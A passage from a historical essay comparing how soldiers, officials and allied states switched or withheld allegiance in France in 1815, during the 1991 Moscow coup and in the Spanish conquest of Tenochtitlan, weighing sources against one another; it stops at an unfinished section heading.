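Common soldiers showed the clearest attachment to Napoleon. Marmont's men mutinied in 1814 when they found that their officers had led them over to the enemy. The battalion at Laffrey joined Napoleon when he was still a long way from winning. Peace under the king had put much of the army out of work, so many soldiers also had a material interest in Napoleon's return, which is a different motive from expecting him to win.

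Attachment to Napoleon didn't always keep soldiers in the ranks. Alexander notes that many deserted in 1814 in the face of defeat, and they fled the field at Waterloo just as suddenly. A soldier could give up on a losing campaign and still return to Napoleon ten months later. Desertion after a defeat is therefore weak evidence that someone has changed his mind about whom he wants to win.

The allegiance of senior officers and officials depended more on who was winning. Ney joined Napoleon only after Grenoble and Lyon had fallen. The prefect Taillepied de Bondy ran the department around Lyon for Napoleon, stayed on for the first months of the king's rule, and then became Napoleon's prefect in Paris. Benjamin Constant, a liberal writer, compared Napoleon to Attila the Hun in March 1815 and was drafting a constitution for him a few weeks later. But Napoleon had just promised the kind of liberal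 government Constant had wanted for years, so Constant may have changed sides on principle.

The public called such people *girouettes*, or weathervanes. In 1815 a satirical *Dictionnaire des girouettes* listed well-known figures with the successive governments they had praised or served. According to Princeton Graphic Arts' *Ce n’est pas la girouette qui tourne, c’est le vent* (2019), its frontispiece shows a man signing every proclamation put in front of him, with one from the government of the year 2440 still to sign. Within weeks a reply defended the people the dictionary mocked, arguing that they had acted for the good of the country and that the dictionary threatened civil peace. Spitzer (2001), in *Malicious memories*, finds a similar defence in what Constant and others later wrote about themselves, which was that the best people should govern whatever the regime.

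The dictionary shows that changing sides could ruin a reputation, but it can't be used to estimate how common the practice was. Its compilers chose famous people who were easy to mock and had no reason to list those who had stayed loyal or gone home. Even careful research may not produce a count. Charcosset's *Trajectoires municipales au prisme des changements de régime* (2014) traces the careers of mayors and deputy mayors in about 130 mostly rural communes near Lyon and concludes that the share of weathervanes among them can't be measured.

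Her figures do show what happened to people who served more than one regime. When Napoleon let the communes elect their mayors and deputies in May 1815, voters in her district filled 269 posts. They re-elected incumbents to 112 of them, or 41.6 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent nationally. After Waterloo the king's administration cancelled the elections and restored the previous officeholders. It automatically reinstated 106 of the 112 but soon dismissed 17 of them. Of the other 157, who had owed their posts to the elections, 107 never held municipal office again. Serving under both rulers was therefore forgivable, at least in a village, but those who had gained office through Napoleon's return found it much harder to regain it.

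### Who paid for changing sides

Many royalists thought the leniency of 1814 had been a mistake. The Siècle's *The White Terror* finds some justification for this view, because officials whom the king had kept on let towns and regiments go over to Napoleon. But the army was the first to change sides in March 1815, and the king had treated it least generously, so his cuts to the army may have done more harm than his leniency.

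On 28 June Louis promised to pardon those who had been led astray but to punish the instigators. The pardon covered what people had done since 23 March, the day he left Lille on his way out of France. It therefore covered people who joined Napoleon in April, when he already ruled the country and they could say they had merely submitted, but not those who had helped to bring the king down by joining Napoleon at Grenoble.

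Fouché, as minister of police, had to draw up the list of traitors. The final version, published on 24 July, named 54 people, including 17 generals to be tried by military courts. La Bédoyère, who had brought the first whole regiment over to Napoleon, was shot by firing squad in August, and Ney in December. Ney's lawyers pointed out that the convention of 3 July had promised that nobody in Paris would suffer for his conduct or opinions. Wellington replied that the promise bound only the commanders who made it, not the king. Bourmont testified against Ney at the trial.

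Far more people lost their jobs. The Siècle cites an estimate of 50,000 to 80,000 dismissals, between a quarter and a third of all state employees, and Alexander adds about 15,000 army officers. Officials who had served Napoleon only before 1814 were usually safe, while those who had sworn loyalty to him again in 1815 often were not, but enforcement varied widely by place. Special courts eventually sentenced some 6,000 people for political offences. In the south, royalist gangs murdered perhaps 300, and in Toulouse they killed one of the king's generals for trying to control them.

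The amnesty law of January 1816 came after most of this damage. It excluded people under house arrest because of the July list, anyone already facing charges over the Hundred Days, and the regicides who had rallied to Napoleon in 1815. Fouché, one of these regicides, went into exile.

Changing sides late could bring rewards, but only to someone with something to offer. Bourmont left three days before Waterloo, and The Siècle notes that he won promotion. Fouché waited until after the battle, but he could help deliver Paris. He kept his ministry only until September, when the king no longer needed him. An ordinary official who took out his white cockade on 8 July brought the king nothing he didn't already have, and his safety depended on what he had done in March and on who held power locally.

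Murat did worst. He deserted Napoleon in 1814, but the other monarchs didn't trust him either, so he returned to Napoleon's side in March 1815 and attacked the Austrians before the French were ready. He lost his army and his throne. Napoleon would not give him a command in France, and a Neapolitan firing squad shot him that October.

The king's government later took back some former opponents, on conditions. In 1817 it appointed Pierre Dulac deputy mayor of Belleville, one of the towns Charcosset studied. Dulac was a liberal whom voters had elected to the same post during the Hundred Days. The prefect explained that Dulac had ability and influence, that most townspeople shared his opinions, and that by accepting the post he had more or less given his word of honour to serve the government loyally.

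## Moscow, August 1991: commanders who complied, waited and then withdrew

A group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow on 19 August 1991. Their attempt collapsed within three days, even though hardly any soldiers joined the other side. In France, by contrast, whole regiments had gone over from one ruler to another.

Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union since 1985. His reforms had weakened the Communist Party's hold on the country's 15 republics, and on 20 August he was due to sign a treaty that would have given them much more power. Boris Yeltsin, elected president of Russia, the largest republic, that June, supported the transfer of power. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB security service, thought the treaty would break up the country. He drew Gorbachev's vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, into a plot to stop it, along with the prime minister, the interior minister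 and the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov.

On 18 August several plotters visited Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea. They asked him to sign an edict authorising their committee, as if he were still in charge (Desk Russie, *Thirty Years Since the August Coup*, 2021). He refused, and they kept him there, cut off from Moscow. Early the next morning the eight-man State Committee for the State of Emergency announced that it had taken over.

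Most onlookers could reasonably have expected the Emergency Committee to win, because its members together ran the army, the police and the KGB. Yeltsin had the Russian parliament building, known as the White House, and could still make telephone calls.

### Three days of orders

Yazov briefed the high command at six in the morning on 19 August. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, then head of the air force, told a Russian parliamentary inquiry six months later that at the briefing Yazov put the armed forces on higher alert, said he wanted no bloodshed, and gave no instructions about using weapons against civilians (transcript in *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*, 1996). About 5,000 soldiers joined the Moscow garrison, with more than 350 tanks and 270 armoured vehicles.

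In *The Russian Military's Role in Politics*, a 1995 study from the US National Defense University, Brusstar and Jones found no evidence that any general at the briefing refused Yazov's orders. They date the briefing a day earlier than Shaposhnikov does, but he doesn't recall any refusals either. He said soon after the coup that Yazov had allowed no questions and that nobody had shown any wish to ask one.

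The generals obeyed an order from their minister, as they would have on any other day. They didn't pick the committee after watching what other generals did, so it is hard to call this an allegiance cascade. Because they were following orders, their obedience is weak evidence of whom they expected or wanted to win.

Some of them began hedging within hours. General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, had joined KGB officials in two planning sessions before the coup. By his own account, Yeltsin reached him at 6.30 that morning and he promised that his paratroopers would guard the White House. But Yazov said in 1994 that Grachev had telephoned him to ask permission to send them. Both accounts could be true, in which case each side could have counted the paratroopers as its own.

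In Leningrad, the Soviet Union's second city, the district commander, General Viktor Samsonov, announced a state of emergency on television. But he also cooperated with the city's reformist mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, and kept his troops out of the city. Brusstar and Jones emphasise the broadcast and think Samsonov turned neutral only in the early hours of 21 August, when the coup was visibly failing. Shaposhnikov emphasised the cooperation with Sobchak. Samsonov was hedging on either account, because he announced an emergency and then didn't enforce it.

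The committee meanwhile suffered a public setback. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the White House and denounced the coup in front of television cameras. The plotters gave a press conference at five that afternoon and seemed nervous and half apologetic, according to Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup*. Soviet television showed Yanaev's hands shaking. A journalist from the party newspaper *Pravda* mentioned in his question that Yeltsin had called the takeover a coup and that there had been a call for a general strike. By evening it was close to common knowledge that Yeltsin was free and that the new rulers were unsure of themselves.

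The generals were still obeying orders at midday on 20 August, when Grachev met Yazov's deputy Vladislav Achalov, Boris Gromov of the interior ministry and several KGB officials to plan an attack on the White House. Grachev later testified that he thought it a "dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself, and Gromov testified that nobody at the meeting refused his task. Yet Brusstar and Jones report that Grachev and Shaposhnikov both negotiated privately with Yeltsin's side during the coup and promised to defy Yazov if he ordered an assault.

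Large crowds surrounded the White House that night, and three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. After Achalov reported on the size of the crowds, Yazov ordered the troops to halt. In the morning he told Kryuchkov that he was "withdrawing from these games". He then met the Collegium, the defence ministry's governing board. The heads of the air force, the navy and the missile forces all called for the troops to leave Moscow, and the Collegium agreed to withdraw them.

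The soldiers drove into Moscow and later withdrew on Yazov's orders, so for most of them, leaving the committee's side took no more of a decision than joining it had.

| Date | Compliance | Hedging | Refusal | Open defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | The high command carries out Yazov's alert, and Samsonov announces an emergency in Leningrad | Grachev promises Yeltsin protection while moving troops for Yazov | President Akaev of Kyrgyzstan sacks his KGB chief and sends police to guard key buildings | A major takes six tanks over to the White House |
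| 20 August | Generals plan an attack on the White House | Shaposhnikov urges Yazov in private to stop, but stays at his post | President Nazarbaev of Kazakhstan calls the committee illegal | No large unit changes sides |
| 21 August | The garrison commander in Volgograd declares for the committee | Samsonov is neutral by the early hours | The Collegium decides to withdraw the troops, and President Karimov of Uzbekistan declares the committee's orders invalid | No large unit changes sides |

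### How many soldiers changed sides

News reports that week suggested that the army was falling apart. *A Lesson in Ineptitude* (Foye, 1991), a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty analysis dated 24 August, cited reports that parts of all three elite divisions in the capital had defected to Yeltsin. About thirty tanks and armoured personnel carriers were soon guarding the White House. There were also reports that two senior airborne commanders had tried to defect and that one was under arrest, which the defence ministry denied.

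Brusstar and Jones concluded that only a few troops had gone over to Yeltsin's side. In the best-documented case, Yeltsin's vice-president, Alexander Rutskoy, talked Major Sergei Yevdokimov into joining the defenders of the White House. Six of the ten tanks under Yevdokimov's command moved to the building.

Part of the disagreement is about scale. "Elements" of three divisions can mean a handful of crews, and even if all thirty vehicles outside the White House had defected, they would have been less than 5 per cent of the tanks and armoured vehicles that Shaposhnikov said had joined the Moscow garrison. Television also made the army look more disloyal than it was. Viewers saw soldiers chatting with Muscovites and telling reporters that they would never fire on civilians, but these soldiers could still hold the positions their officers had given them. Many also said that they had no ammunition,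 but General Konstantin Kobets, who organised the military defence of the White House, later told the parliamentary inquiry that the vehicles had deployed with ammunition, as the plans required.

Yeltsin's side also had good reason to exaggerate. The White House issued statements claiming that various forces had rallied to it, and each one gave other officers a reason to reconsider. Foye, writing three days after the coup, had little other evidence, but Brusstar and Jones could use the depositions that prosecutors took from the generals. Those witnesses wanted to look good, yet Grachev and Gromov admitted planning the attack when they would have looked better claiming to have refused. Their admissions are strong evidence that the high command obeyed until the last night.

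### Why the attack never came

The political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which has a chapter on the Moscow coup, treats coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority). According to Orbach's (2017) summary of the chapter in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the committee had far more force than Yeltsin, but his people persuaded the army and the public that officers were deserting it in large numbers. The committee came to believe this too and called off the attack, almost certain that its troops would disobey. On this account, false reports of defection had the same effect as real defections.

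Singh finds that coups led from the top of an army usually succeed, so this one is an especially hard case for him. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* finds his analysis of the coup compelling but raises a general objection that also applies here. Plotters may send a feeble message because their case is feeble, which would make the message a symptom of their weakness rather than its cause.

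Brusstar and Jones put more weight on the crowds. Commanders at every level were willing to deploy troops but reluctant to use them against people, and an assault risked a massacre and perhaps a civil war. Officers had bad memories of earlier crackdowns. In April 1989 soldiers broke up a rally in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, leaving twenty people dead, and the public blamed the army. In January 1991 an attack on a television station in Vilnius, Lithuania, killed fourteen, and Gorbachev claimed to have known nothing about it. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) quotes a complaint that since 1988 orders to deploy against civilians had come only by telephone. The plotters wouldn't put their orders in writing either. A commander who attacked the White House could therefore expect to take the blame, perhaps even if the coup succeeded.

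The commanders' restraint came from caution as well as conscience, and it had limits. Brusstar and Jones found no evidence that the defence ministry refused to use force in the earlier crises. In October 1993, during Yeltsin's conflict with parliament, the army sided with him and attacked the same White House with tanks. Some of the same men were in command, including Grachev.

Others point to splits in the army that long predated August. Foye describes a largely conservative high command and a more liberal body of junior and middle-ranking officers, many of whom had apparently voted for Yeltsin in June. This would explain why a major changed sides but no division commander did. It explains the withdrawal less well, because that came from the top. Achalov, one of the coup's keenest supporters in the defence ministry, presumably wasn't trying to help Yeltsin, yet according to Gromov he argued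 most forcefully that the attack couldn't be carried out.

The committee itself also hesitated. The Spectator's *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* (2026), a review of a new history by Robert Service, reports that the plotters listed 50 people to arrest, with Yeltsin at the top, and caught none of them. Foye thought only a fast and brutal crackdown could have worked, because it would have given unhappy soldiers no time to defect and nobody to defect to. Conservatives who were waiting, including much of the Communist Party, might then have joined. Yazov seems never to have wanted such a crackdown. When Leningrad radio announced on 20 August that the air force supported Yeltsin, Yazov summoned Shaposhnikov. Shaposhnikov told him that the army was doing wrong, but Yazov let him go. Shaposhnikov told the inquiry that he himself would never have got out if Yazov had been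 fully committed.

The explanations imply different responses to an order to attack. On Singh's account, commanders would have obeyed if they had been sure that everyone else would. If they were unwilling to kill civilians, they would have refused even then. If the army's internal split was decisive, the generals would have passed the order down and the majors and captains would have refused it. But Yazov stopped the operation before anyone had to choose. The evidence therefore doesn't support the common claim, repeated in the Spectator review, that the army refused to fire on the crowd. Some officers had promised to refuse, but such promises are easy to make when the other side may be about to win.

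Records made during the three days would help most, especially if they showed what each commander had heard about other units before he began to hold back. It would count against Singh if officers hesitated before hearing of any defections, or if they had heard that the army was united and still wouldn't attack. If commanders far from any crowd also held back, fear of a massacre couldn't be the whole reason. The committee's discussions on the night of 20 August matter too, because the crowd and the rumours of disloyalty might both have frightened it. The surviving accounts come mostly from men who were facing prosecution or dismissal.

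The crowd probably mattered most, because Yazov halted the troops after hearing how large it was. The rumours may well have made him doubt that his soldiers would push through it. Neither would have stopped a leader willing to accept hundreds of deaths, so his reluctance to kill was also necessary.

### Provinces that waited, resisted or joined

Outside Moscow, local leaders had to choose sides with much less information. Many Russians later believed that only Moscow and Leningrad had resisted. Kurilla (2021), in *Regional resistance to the coup attempt in August 1991*, argues that this is a myth that arose partly because the committee's censorship kept provincial protests off television.

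The Russian parliament's inquiry concluded that the authorities in many regions had waited. It named ten regions that had directly supported the plotters: North Ossetia, Tatarstan, Checheno-Ingushetia, Altai, Krasnodar, Lipetsk, Nizhny Novgorod, Orenburg, Rostov and Ryazan. Russia had more than 80 regions, so open supporters were a small minority. But the parliament was judging its defeated opponents, and a region's leaders didn't speak for everyone in it. In at least four of the ten (Altai, Krasnodar, Nizhny Novgorod and Ryazan), people protested or local deputies organised resistance. Kurilla doesn't give totals for the regions that waited or resisted.

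He studied one city, Volgograd, closely. By midday on 19 August people had put up leaflets with Yeltsin's decree against the coup, and that evening a crowd of at least 2,000 marched on the regional government's offices. The leaders inside recognised Russia's elected authorities as lawful but asked people not to strike, and they mainly told the crowd, in effect, that events in Moscow were none of Volgograd's business. The local army and police chiefs reported that they had no orders and would do nothing for now. The next day more than 20,000 people rallied against the committee.

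On 21 August, after waiting two days, the garrison commander, General Avvakumov, told the regional council that the committee was lawful, that Yeltsin's decrees were not to be carried out, and that he was now the city's military commandant. The police chief backed him. The coup ended a few hours later. Avvakumov had joined the losing side, probably because clear orders from Moscow had at last arrived. Because news and orders travelled at different speeds, an officer who kept to official channels could be the last to learn that his superiors had given up.

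Kurilla thinks Volgograd resisted the coup because voters had elected many independent deputies in March 1990 and those deputies had founded their own newspapers. The head of the regional council, Valery Makharadze, was also in Moscow with Yeltsin during the coup and passed on news by telephone. Earlier research had identified six Russian regions, including Volgograd, where reformers held a majority or an influential bloc on the council. None of the six is among the ten regions that supported the coup. That fits Kurilla's explanation but supports it only weakly, because chance alone would produce the same result nearly half the time.

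There is better evidence from Smolensk, where regional deputies leaned towards Yeltsin on the morning of 20 August, although his decrees of 19 August didn't arrive until the 21st. The deputies may have heard about the decrees by other means, but they can't have been waiting for proof that he would win. In the Kemerovo coalfield, 41 of 101 mining enterprises were on strike by 20 August. The deputies and miners chose a side while the tanks were still in Moscow, and most of them had supported Yeltsin or reform before the coup.

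### Five presidents in Central Asia

The leaders of the Soviet republics had more freedom than provincial officials, and their choices are easier to date. Brown (1991), in *Central Asia*, followed the five Central Asian presidents day by day.

Askar Akaev of Kyrgyzstan resisted at once, though he had little choice. Local Communists were trying to remove him, and the regional military commander threatened him with tanks on the first morning. Akaev dismissed the republic's KGB chief, sent police to block the approaches to the party headquarters and the television centre, and had Yeltsin's appeal broadcast every two hours. Nursultan Nazarbaev of Kazakhstan was more careful. On 19 August he appealed for calm and reminded army and KGB units of their duty to the constitution, and on the 20th he denounced the committee outright.

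Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan complained about Gorbachev's reforms on the first day without endorsing the coup. He declared the committee's orders invalid on 21 August, when the coup was already failing. Saparmurad Niyazov of Turkmenistan took no public position on the committee and cancelled its orders on the 22nd, though he had apparently never carried them out. In Tajikistan, Kakhar Makhkamov reportedly said on the 19th that he supported the coup in principle, but by the morning of the 22nd he was calling it a tragedy. The report of his support comes from a progressive deputy who may have wanted to embarrass him, so Makhkamov's change of mind may have been less abrupt than it looks.

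The two presidents who moved early were reformers, and the three who had been suppressing democrats at home waited or leaned towards the committee. Political sympathy therefore predicts quite well who would wait. Expectations about which side would win better explain when the latecomers moved, since the committee's aims did not change between 19 and 22 August. But even Karimov had reasons to distrust the plotters. They wanted to stop the treaty that would have strengthened his republic, and on 20 August his government reaffirmed Uzbekistan's sovereignty without criticising them.

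### Gorbachev returns to a different country

Gorbachev had little power left when he flew back to Moscow on the night of 21 August. He would have regained it if the people who had obeyed the committee had simply returned to their former allegiance. He appointed General Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff, as acting defence minister, but Yeltsin had Moiseev dismissed within about a day. According to Foye, investigators suspected Moiseev of having at least waited to see who would win. Gorbachev also defended the Communist Party as a possible instrument of reform. Yeltsin suspended its activity in Russia, and Gorbachev resigned as its leader on 24 August.

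Yeltsin had been gathering power since the first morning. The Centre for European Reform describes his actions as a second coup because by 21 August he had taken authority over the Russian economy and Soviet security forces in Russia. Meanwhile, he was publicly demanding Gorbachev's return. In *The August Coup*, the historian Siegelbaum compares this with 1917, when General Kornilov's coup failed and the Bolsheviks, who claimed credit for stopping him, benefited instead of the government he had tried to overthrow.

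The republics didn't return to the old arrangement either. Nearly all left the union within weeks, according to The Moscow Times (2019), though some did so only on paper at first. In Uzbekistan, Karimov took control of the KGB and interior ministry troops and ordered a draft law on independence. Brown thinks Karimov feared Yeltsin's victorious democrats at least as much as he had feared the committee. An official who abandoned the coup to protect his own position had no reason to restore a president who could no longer protect it. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December, and *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics* attributes this directly to changes the failed coup set in motion.

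The union had been weakening for years and these alternatives already existed, but the coup removed many people's main reason for waiting. Before August, a republic that broke away risked a crackdown by the army, the KGB and the party. After August, the army had shown that it didn't want to carry one out, and Yeltsin was dismantling the KGB and the party.

### Changing the story afterwards

Officers began to revise their accounts almost immediately. By 24 August a deputy defence minister, Yury Yashin, was telling reporters that the Collegium had ordered the withdrawal before it was clear that the coup would fail, and he presented the ministry as the first state institution to actively oppose the coup. Foye, in *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (1991), notes that Yashin was clearly trying to deflect criticism from the army. His timing is broadly right, but the troops had already halted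 the night before, and the Collegium had carried out Yazov's orders for two days.

Shaposhnikov later claimed that he had been ready to launch an air attack on the Kremlin if Yazov ordered an assault on the White House. This may be true, but it was never tested. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Russian Bonparte* (1993) instead counts him and Grachev among the main military participants in the coup. The accounts conflict partly because each man had kept a place on both sides. Hedging served them well, as Shaposhnikov became Soviet defence minister within days and Grachev became Russia's defence minister the following year.

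As minister, Shaposhnikov helped decide what counted as guilt. He told the inquiry that practically everyone had obeyed Yazov's directive and that there was no reason to accuse anyone for it. He had removed commanders who went further, such as by holding meetings in support of the committee or punishing subordinates who opposed it. Kobets put the total at 31 dismissals from the high command and 316 discharged generals and officers. Excusing those who had only obeyed the directive was sensible for an army that couldn't spare most of its leaders, but it also cleared Shaposhnikov, who had obeyed it himself. The arrested plotters, including Yazov, received an amnesty in 1994.

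Civilians' recollections can also differ from documents of the time. A member of the Volgograd council's presidium later recalled that its resolution of 19 August had six points, including a call for civil disobedience if the committee tried to seize power there by force. The version printed in a newspaper on 21 August had only five points and no such call. Editors may have cut it, or he may have remembered the resolution as bolder than it was.

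Officers could also lose their posts over false accusations. Kobets told the inquiry that his commission had received a great many letters accusing commanders of every rank of backing the coup. The ministry dismissed the head of a military school in Kolomna, near Moscow, on the basis of such letters. When investigators looked more closely, they found that he had done the opposite of what his accusers claimed.

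## Mexico, 1520–1521: two Spanish defeats and what the allies did

In the war that destroyed the Aztec capital, whole city-states chose sides, each with its own army and reasons for fighting, whereas people in France and Moscow chose between rulers of their own country. The Spanish commander, Hernán Cortés, suffered two serious defeats a year apart. His most important ally stayed with him after the first, which was much bloodier. Nearly all his allies seem to have gone home after the second, but they began to come back about two weeks later.

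The Mexica lived in their capital, Tenochtitlan, on a lake island where Mexico City now stands, and collected tribute from much of central Mexico. Tlaxcala, to the east, had resisted incorporation into their empire for decades, the archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press). Cortés wrote in a letter that Tlaxcala's leaders told him they had gone without salt and cotton to stay free (American Historical Association, *Cortés Meets Xicotencatl, Tlaxcala Chief*).

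Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. Tlaxcala fought him that September and then allied with him. The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), thinks the Tlaxcalans gave in because Cortés was burning their villages and they could not risk having a second powerful enemy.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November with Tlaxcalan warriors. The following May, while he was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fled along the causeways on the night of 30 June 1520, known in Spanish tradition as the Noche Triste, or sad night. Townsend puts the dead at 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans.

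### What Tlaxcala decided

The survivors won a battle at Otumba on the way and reached Tlaxcala on 8 July, according to Cossich Vielman and Jaramillo Arango (2020). They didn't know how the Tlaxcalans would receive them. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, one of the soldiers, recalled that people in the first town fed them but expected gold or jade in return (quoted in Juárez, 2020, *La que pudo haber sido traición*). Then the rulers arrived and embraced them. One ruler, Maxixcatzin, had lost a daughter in the flight.

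Cuitláhuac, the new Mexica ruler, soon sent ambassadors to Tlaxcala. According to Vázquez Morales (2020) in *La alianza hispano tlaxcalteca*, they asked Tlaxcala to forget past grievances and join the other peoples of the region in killing the wounded Spaniards. In return, they offered an alliance with the Mexica, along with salt, cloth, gold and other goods that Tlaxcala had lacked.

A young commander, Xicotencatl, wanted to accept. Maxixcatzin replied that the Mexica were seeking peace for their own benefit and would attack Tlaxcala once the Spaniards were dead. He was suspicious that such a strong people were asking for peace as if they were few and had always lost. He argued that the Spaniards were recovering and that with their help Tlaxcala could take the riches of Tenochtitlan. He then called Xicotencatl a coward and a traitor and pushed him down some steps. The ambassadors left without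 an agreement.

If this account is right, the Mexica offer failed mainly because Tlaxcala could not make the Mexica keep their promise. The offer required Tlaxcala to first destroy the Spaniards, the only force that might deter a Mexica attack. Xicotencatl soon went to Cortés, asked for his friendship and offered to help him attack Tepeaca, a neighbouring province allied with the Mexica. He may have changed his mind, or been protecting himself after losing the argument.

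### The price of staying

The chronicler Diego Muñoz Camargo, whose parents were Spanish and Tlaxcalan, wrote later in the century that Cortés promised the Tlaxcalans part of everything he conquered in return for their support, and in particular a share of Cholula, Huexotzinco and Tepeaca. Troops from Cholula and Huexotzinco joined Cortés's next campaign, so if he made this promise, he was offering Tlaxcala a share of two of his other allies.

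There is good reason to doubt the details. Carballo explains that Muñoz Camargo took his history to King Philip II as part of a Tlaxcalan effort to win concessions by stressing the state's loyalty to Spain, and a promise from Cortés would have supported their case. The historian Federico Navarrete nonetheless accepts that Tlaxcala demanded better terms, which he dates from October 1520 in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan*. By then Tlaxcalans had been fighting beside the Spaniards again for two months, so the new terms may have followed the decision to stay instead of causing it.

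Vázquez Morales thinks a real alliance was possible only at this point, because each side now knew what it could get from the other. Juárez keeps the traditional date of September 1519 for the alliance and argues that Tlaxcala kept its pact out of loyalty to its own principles, since breaking it after a defeat would have been cowardly. On Juárez's account, an existing ally stood by Cortés after a disaster, whereas on Vázquez Morales's, the Tlaxcalans made their main commitment when he was at his weakest and most willing to bargain.

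No record of the debate dates from the time. Townsend notes that Cortés's letters are the only documents certainly written during the conquest by someone who was there, and that no Indigenous accounts survive from the 1520s or 1530s. Hassig adds that all the first-hand accounts are Spanish and that most were written years after the events. Maxixcatzin's speech is therefore best read as a later writer's idea of what a Tlaxcalan ally should have said. The outline of the decision is much more certain, because the Tlaxcalans could have killed the Spaniards and didn't.

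### Rebuilding the coalition

Tlaxcala also had an urgent reason to keep Cortés. A strong Mexica garrison had moved into Tepeaca while he was recovering, and Maxixcatzin feared an attack. Vázquez Morales's *Los tlaxcaltecas en la conquista del Valle de Puebla-Tlaxcala* (2020) describes the campaign that began in August. People in the town of Quecholac hardly cared whether they answered to the Mexica, the Tlaxcalans or the Spaniards, though they still put up some resistance. The rulers of Tepeaca replied that the Mexica were their lords and friends and that they would not obey strangers, but they submitted after losing a battle.

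Meanwhile, the Mexica were trying to keep their subject towns loyal. Some answered Cuitláhuac's call for help, while others stayed neutral or refused. Townsend reports that the Mexica offered a year's relief from tribute to towns that did not go over to the Spaniards. Cortés burned towns that received Mexica messengers and treated well those that submitted, and the immediate threat of being burned was more persuasive than the tribute relief.

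Reinforcements helped too. Seven ships reached the coast in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521. Townsend argues that these ships mattered more than any weapon the Spaniards had with them, because they showed that the Spaniards could replace their losses. A state choosing sides could consider how many more Spaniards might come, as well as the few hundred already there.

The coalition's size changed greatly over the next year. In the table below, the figures for 1520 come from Vázquez Morales, those for May 1521 from Cortés's third letter to the emperor (in Global Grey's edition of his despatches), and those for July from Díaz's memoirs (in Project Gutenberg's English edition).

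| Date | Allied warriors reported | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| August 1520 | About 8,000 | The Tepeaca campaign begins |
| December 1520 | 110,000, of whom 80,000 march | The army leaves Tlaxcala for the lake |
| May 1521 | More than 75,000 | The siege of Tenochtitlan begins |
| Early July 1521 | About 170 | Most allies have gone home |
| Mid-July 1521 | More than 2,000 from Texcoco, then many others | The allies return |

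These are chroniclers' round numbers, and the large ones may be far too high. But Cortés had only about 900 Spaniards when he reviewed his troops in April 1521, so even if he exaggerated the number of his allies tenfold, they greatly outnumbered the Spaniards.

### The defeat during the siege

In the first weeks of the siege, more towns joined Cortés because he was advancing. After two days of fighting in the city, the people of Xochimilco and some Otomí villages came to offer their services and apologised for taking so long, according to a passage from his letters in Fitch (2004), *Cortés Wins New Indian Allies and Strategizes How Best to Deploy the Brigantines*. Several other lake towns soon asked for peace and promised warriors, canoes and food, but Díaz complains that they sent very little food. They may have been hedging or had little to spare.

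On 30 June 1521 Cortés tried to break through to the great market. His men crossed a gap in the causeway without filling it properly, and the Mexica ambushed them and drove them back into the water. Cortés was wounded. Díaz puts the Spanish losses at about sixty men, most of whom the Mexica took alive. Cortés writes, in Fitch (2004), *Mexicas Inflict Casualties on the Spaniards*, that he had warned his captains about such gaps. Díaz recalls that the royal treasurer, Julián de Alderete, blamed Cortés for urging everyone forward.

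The Mexica publicized their victory. They threw Spaniards' heads at Alvarado's men and shouted that Cortés was dead, and the Tlaxcalans there believed them. They sacrificed prisoners on a temple platform in view of the Spanish camp. Cuauhtémoc, by then the Mexica leader, sent severed hands and feet and horses' heads to the towns allied with Cortés. He told them that more than half the Spaniards were dead and threatened to kill everyone in any town that did not send him ambassadors. Mexica priests promised that the rest of the Spaniards would die within eight or ten days.

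The forces from Tlaxcala, Texcoco, Huexotzinco and Cholula then agreed to go home and left without telling the Spaniards. Díaz counts about 40 men who stayed with Cortés, 50 with Gonzalo de Sandoval and 80 with Alvarado. Those who remained told Cortés that the others feared the prophecy and the Mexica threats. The men who left had seen how many Spaniards were dead or wounded, and had lost more than 1,200 of their own. They also remembered that Xicotencatl had warned that all the Spaniards would die, and Cortés's hanging of him at Texcoco did not deter them from leaving.

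Díaz doesn't report that any of these forces joined the Mexica. The lake towns stopped helping Cortés but didn't help the Mexica either, and waited to see who would win. As in Petrograd and Moscow, people stopped serving one side without fighting for the other. Cuauhtémoc therefore gained some time but no additional troops.

### Why they came back

The Spaniards used the time to defend their camps and cut off the city's food and water. Díaz credits this plan to Suchel, a Texcocan lord who had stayed. Twelve or thirteen days after the defeat, the Spaniards were still alive and the prophecy had failed. Suchel asked his brother, the ruler of Texcoco, to send his army, and more than 2,000 men arrived within two days. Many Tlaxcalans and Huexotzincans followed, but few Cholulans.

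Cortés made it easy for the allies to return. He told them they deserved death for deserting in battle but that he would pardon them because they did not know Spanish military law. He could hardly have punished thousands of armed men whose help he needed. He also reminded them of the plunder to come and promised land and slaves to the leaders who had stayed.

Townsend doubts that the allies returned because of the prophecy and suggests they made a practical calculation. In Cortés's account, messengers first brought news of another ship at Veracruz, along with powder and crossbows, and the surrounding peoples then came over to him. Díaz, who wrote some four decades later, also had a religious reason to tell the story as he did, since it shows the Mexica gods to be liars. But the two explanations are compatible, because a failed prediction and a new shipment of weapons would both have made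 a Spanish victory look more likely, and everyone could easily check a prophecy with a deadline.

It is also uncertain how many of the allies left. Townsend writes only that many withdrew. Díaz may have exaggerated the number because the Spaniards look braver if they held out almost alone, and he has Cortés tell the returning allies that he had never needed them. Tlaxcalan writers had reason to play the departure down. In the passage Juárez quotes, Muñoz Camargo describes the Tlaxcalans as determined to follow Cortés until they died or won, which is inconsistent with their going home for two weeks.

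### Why the two defeats had different effects

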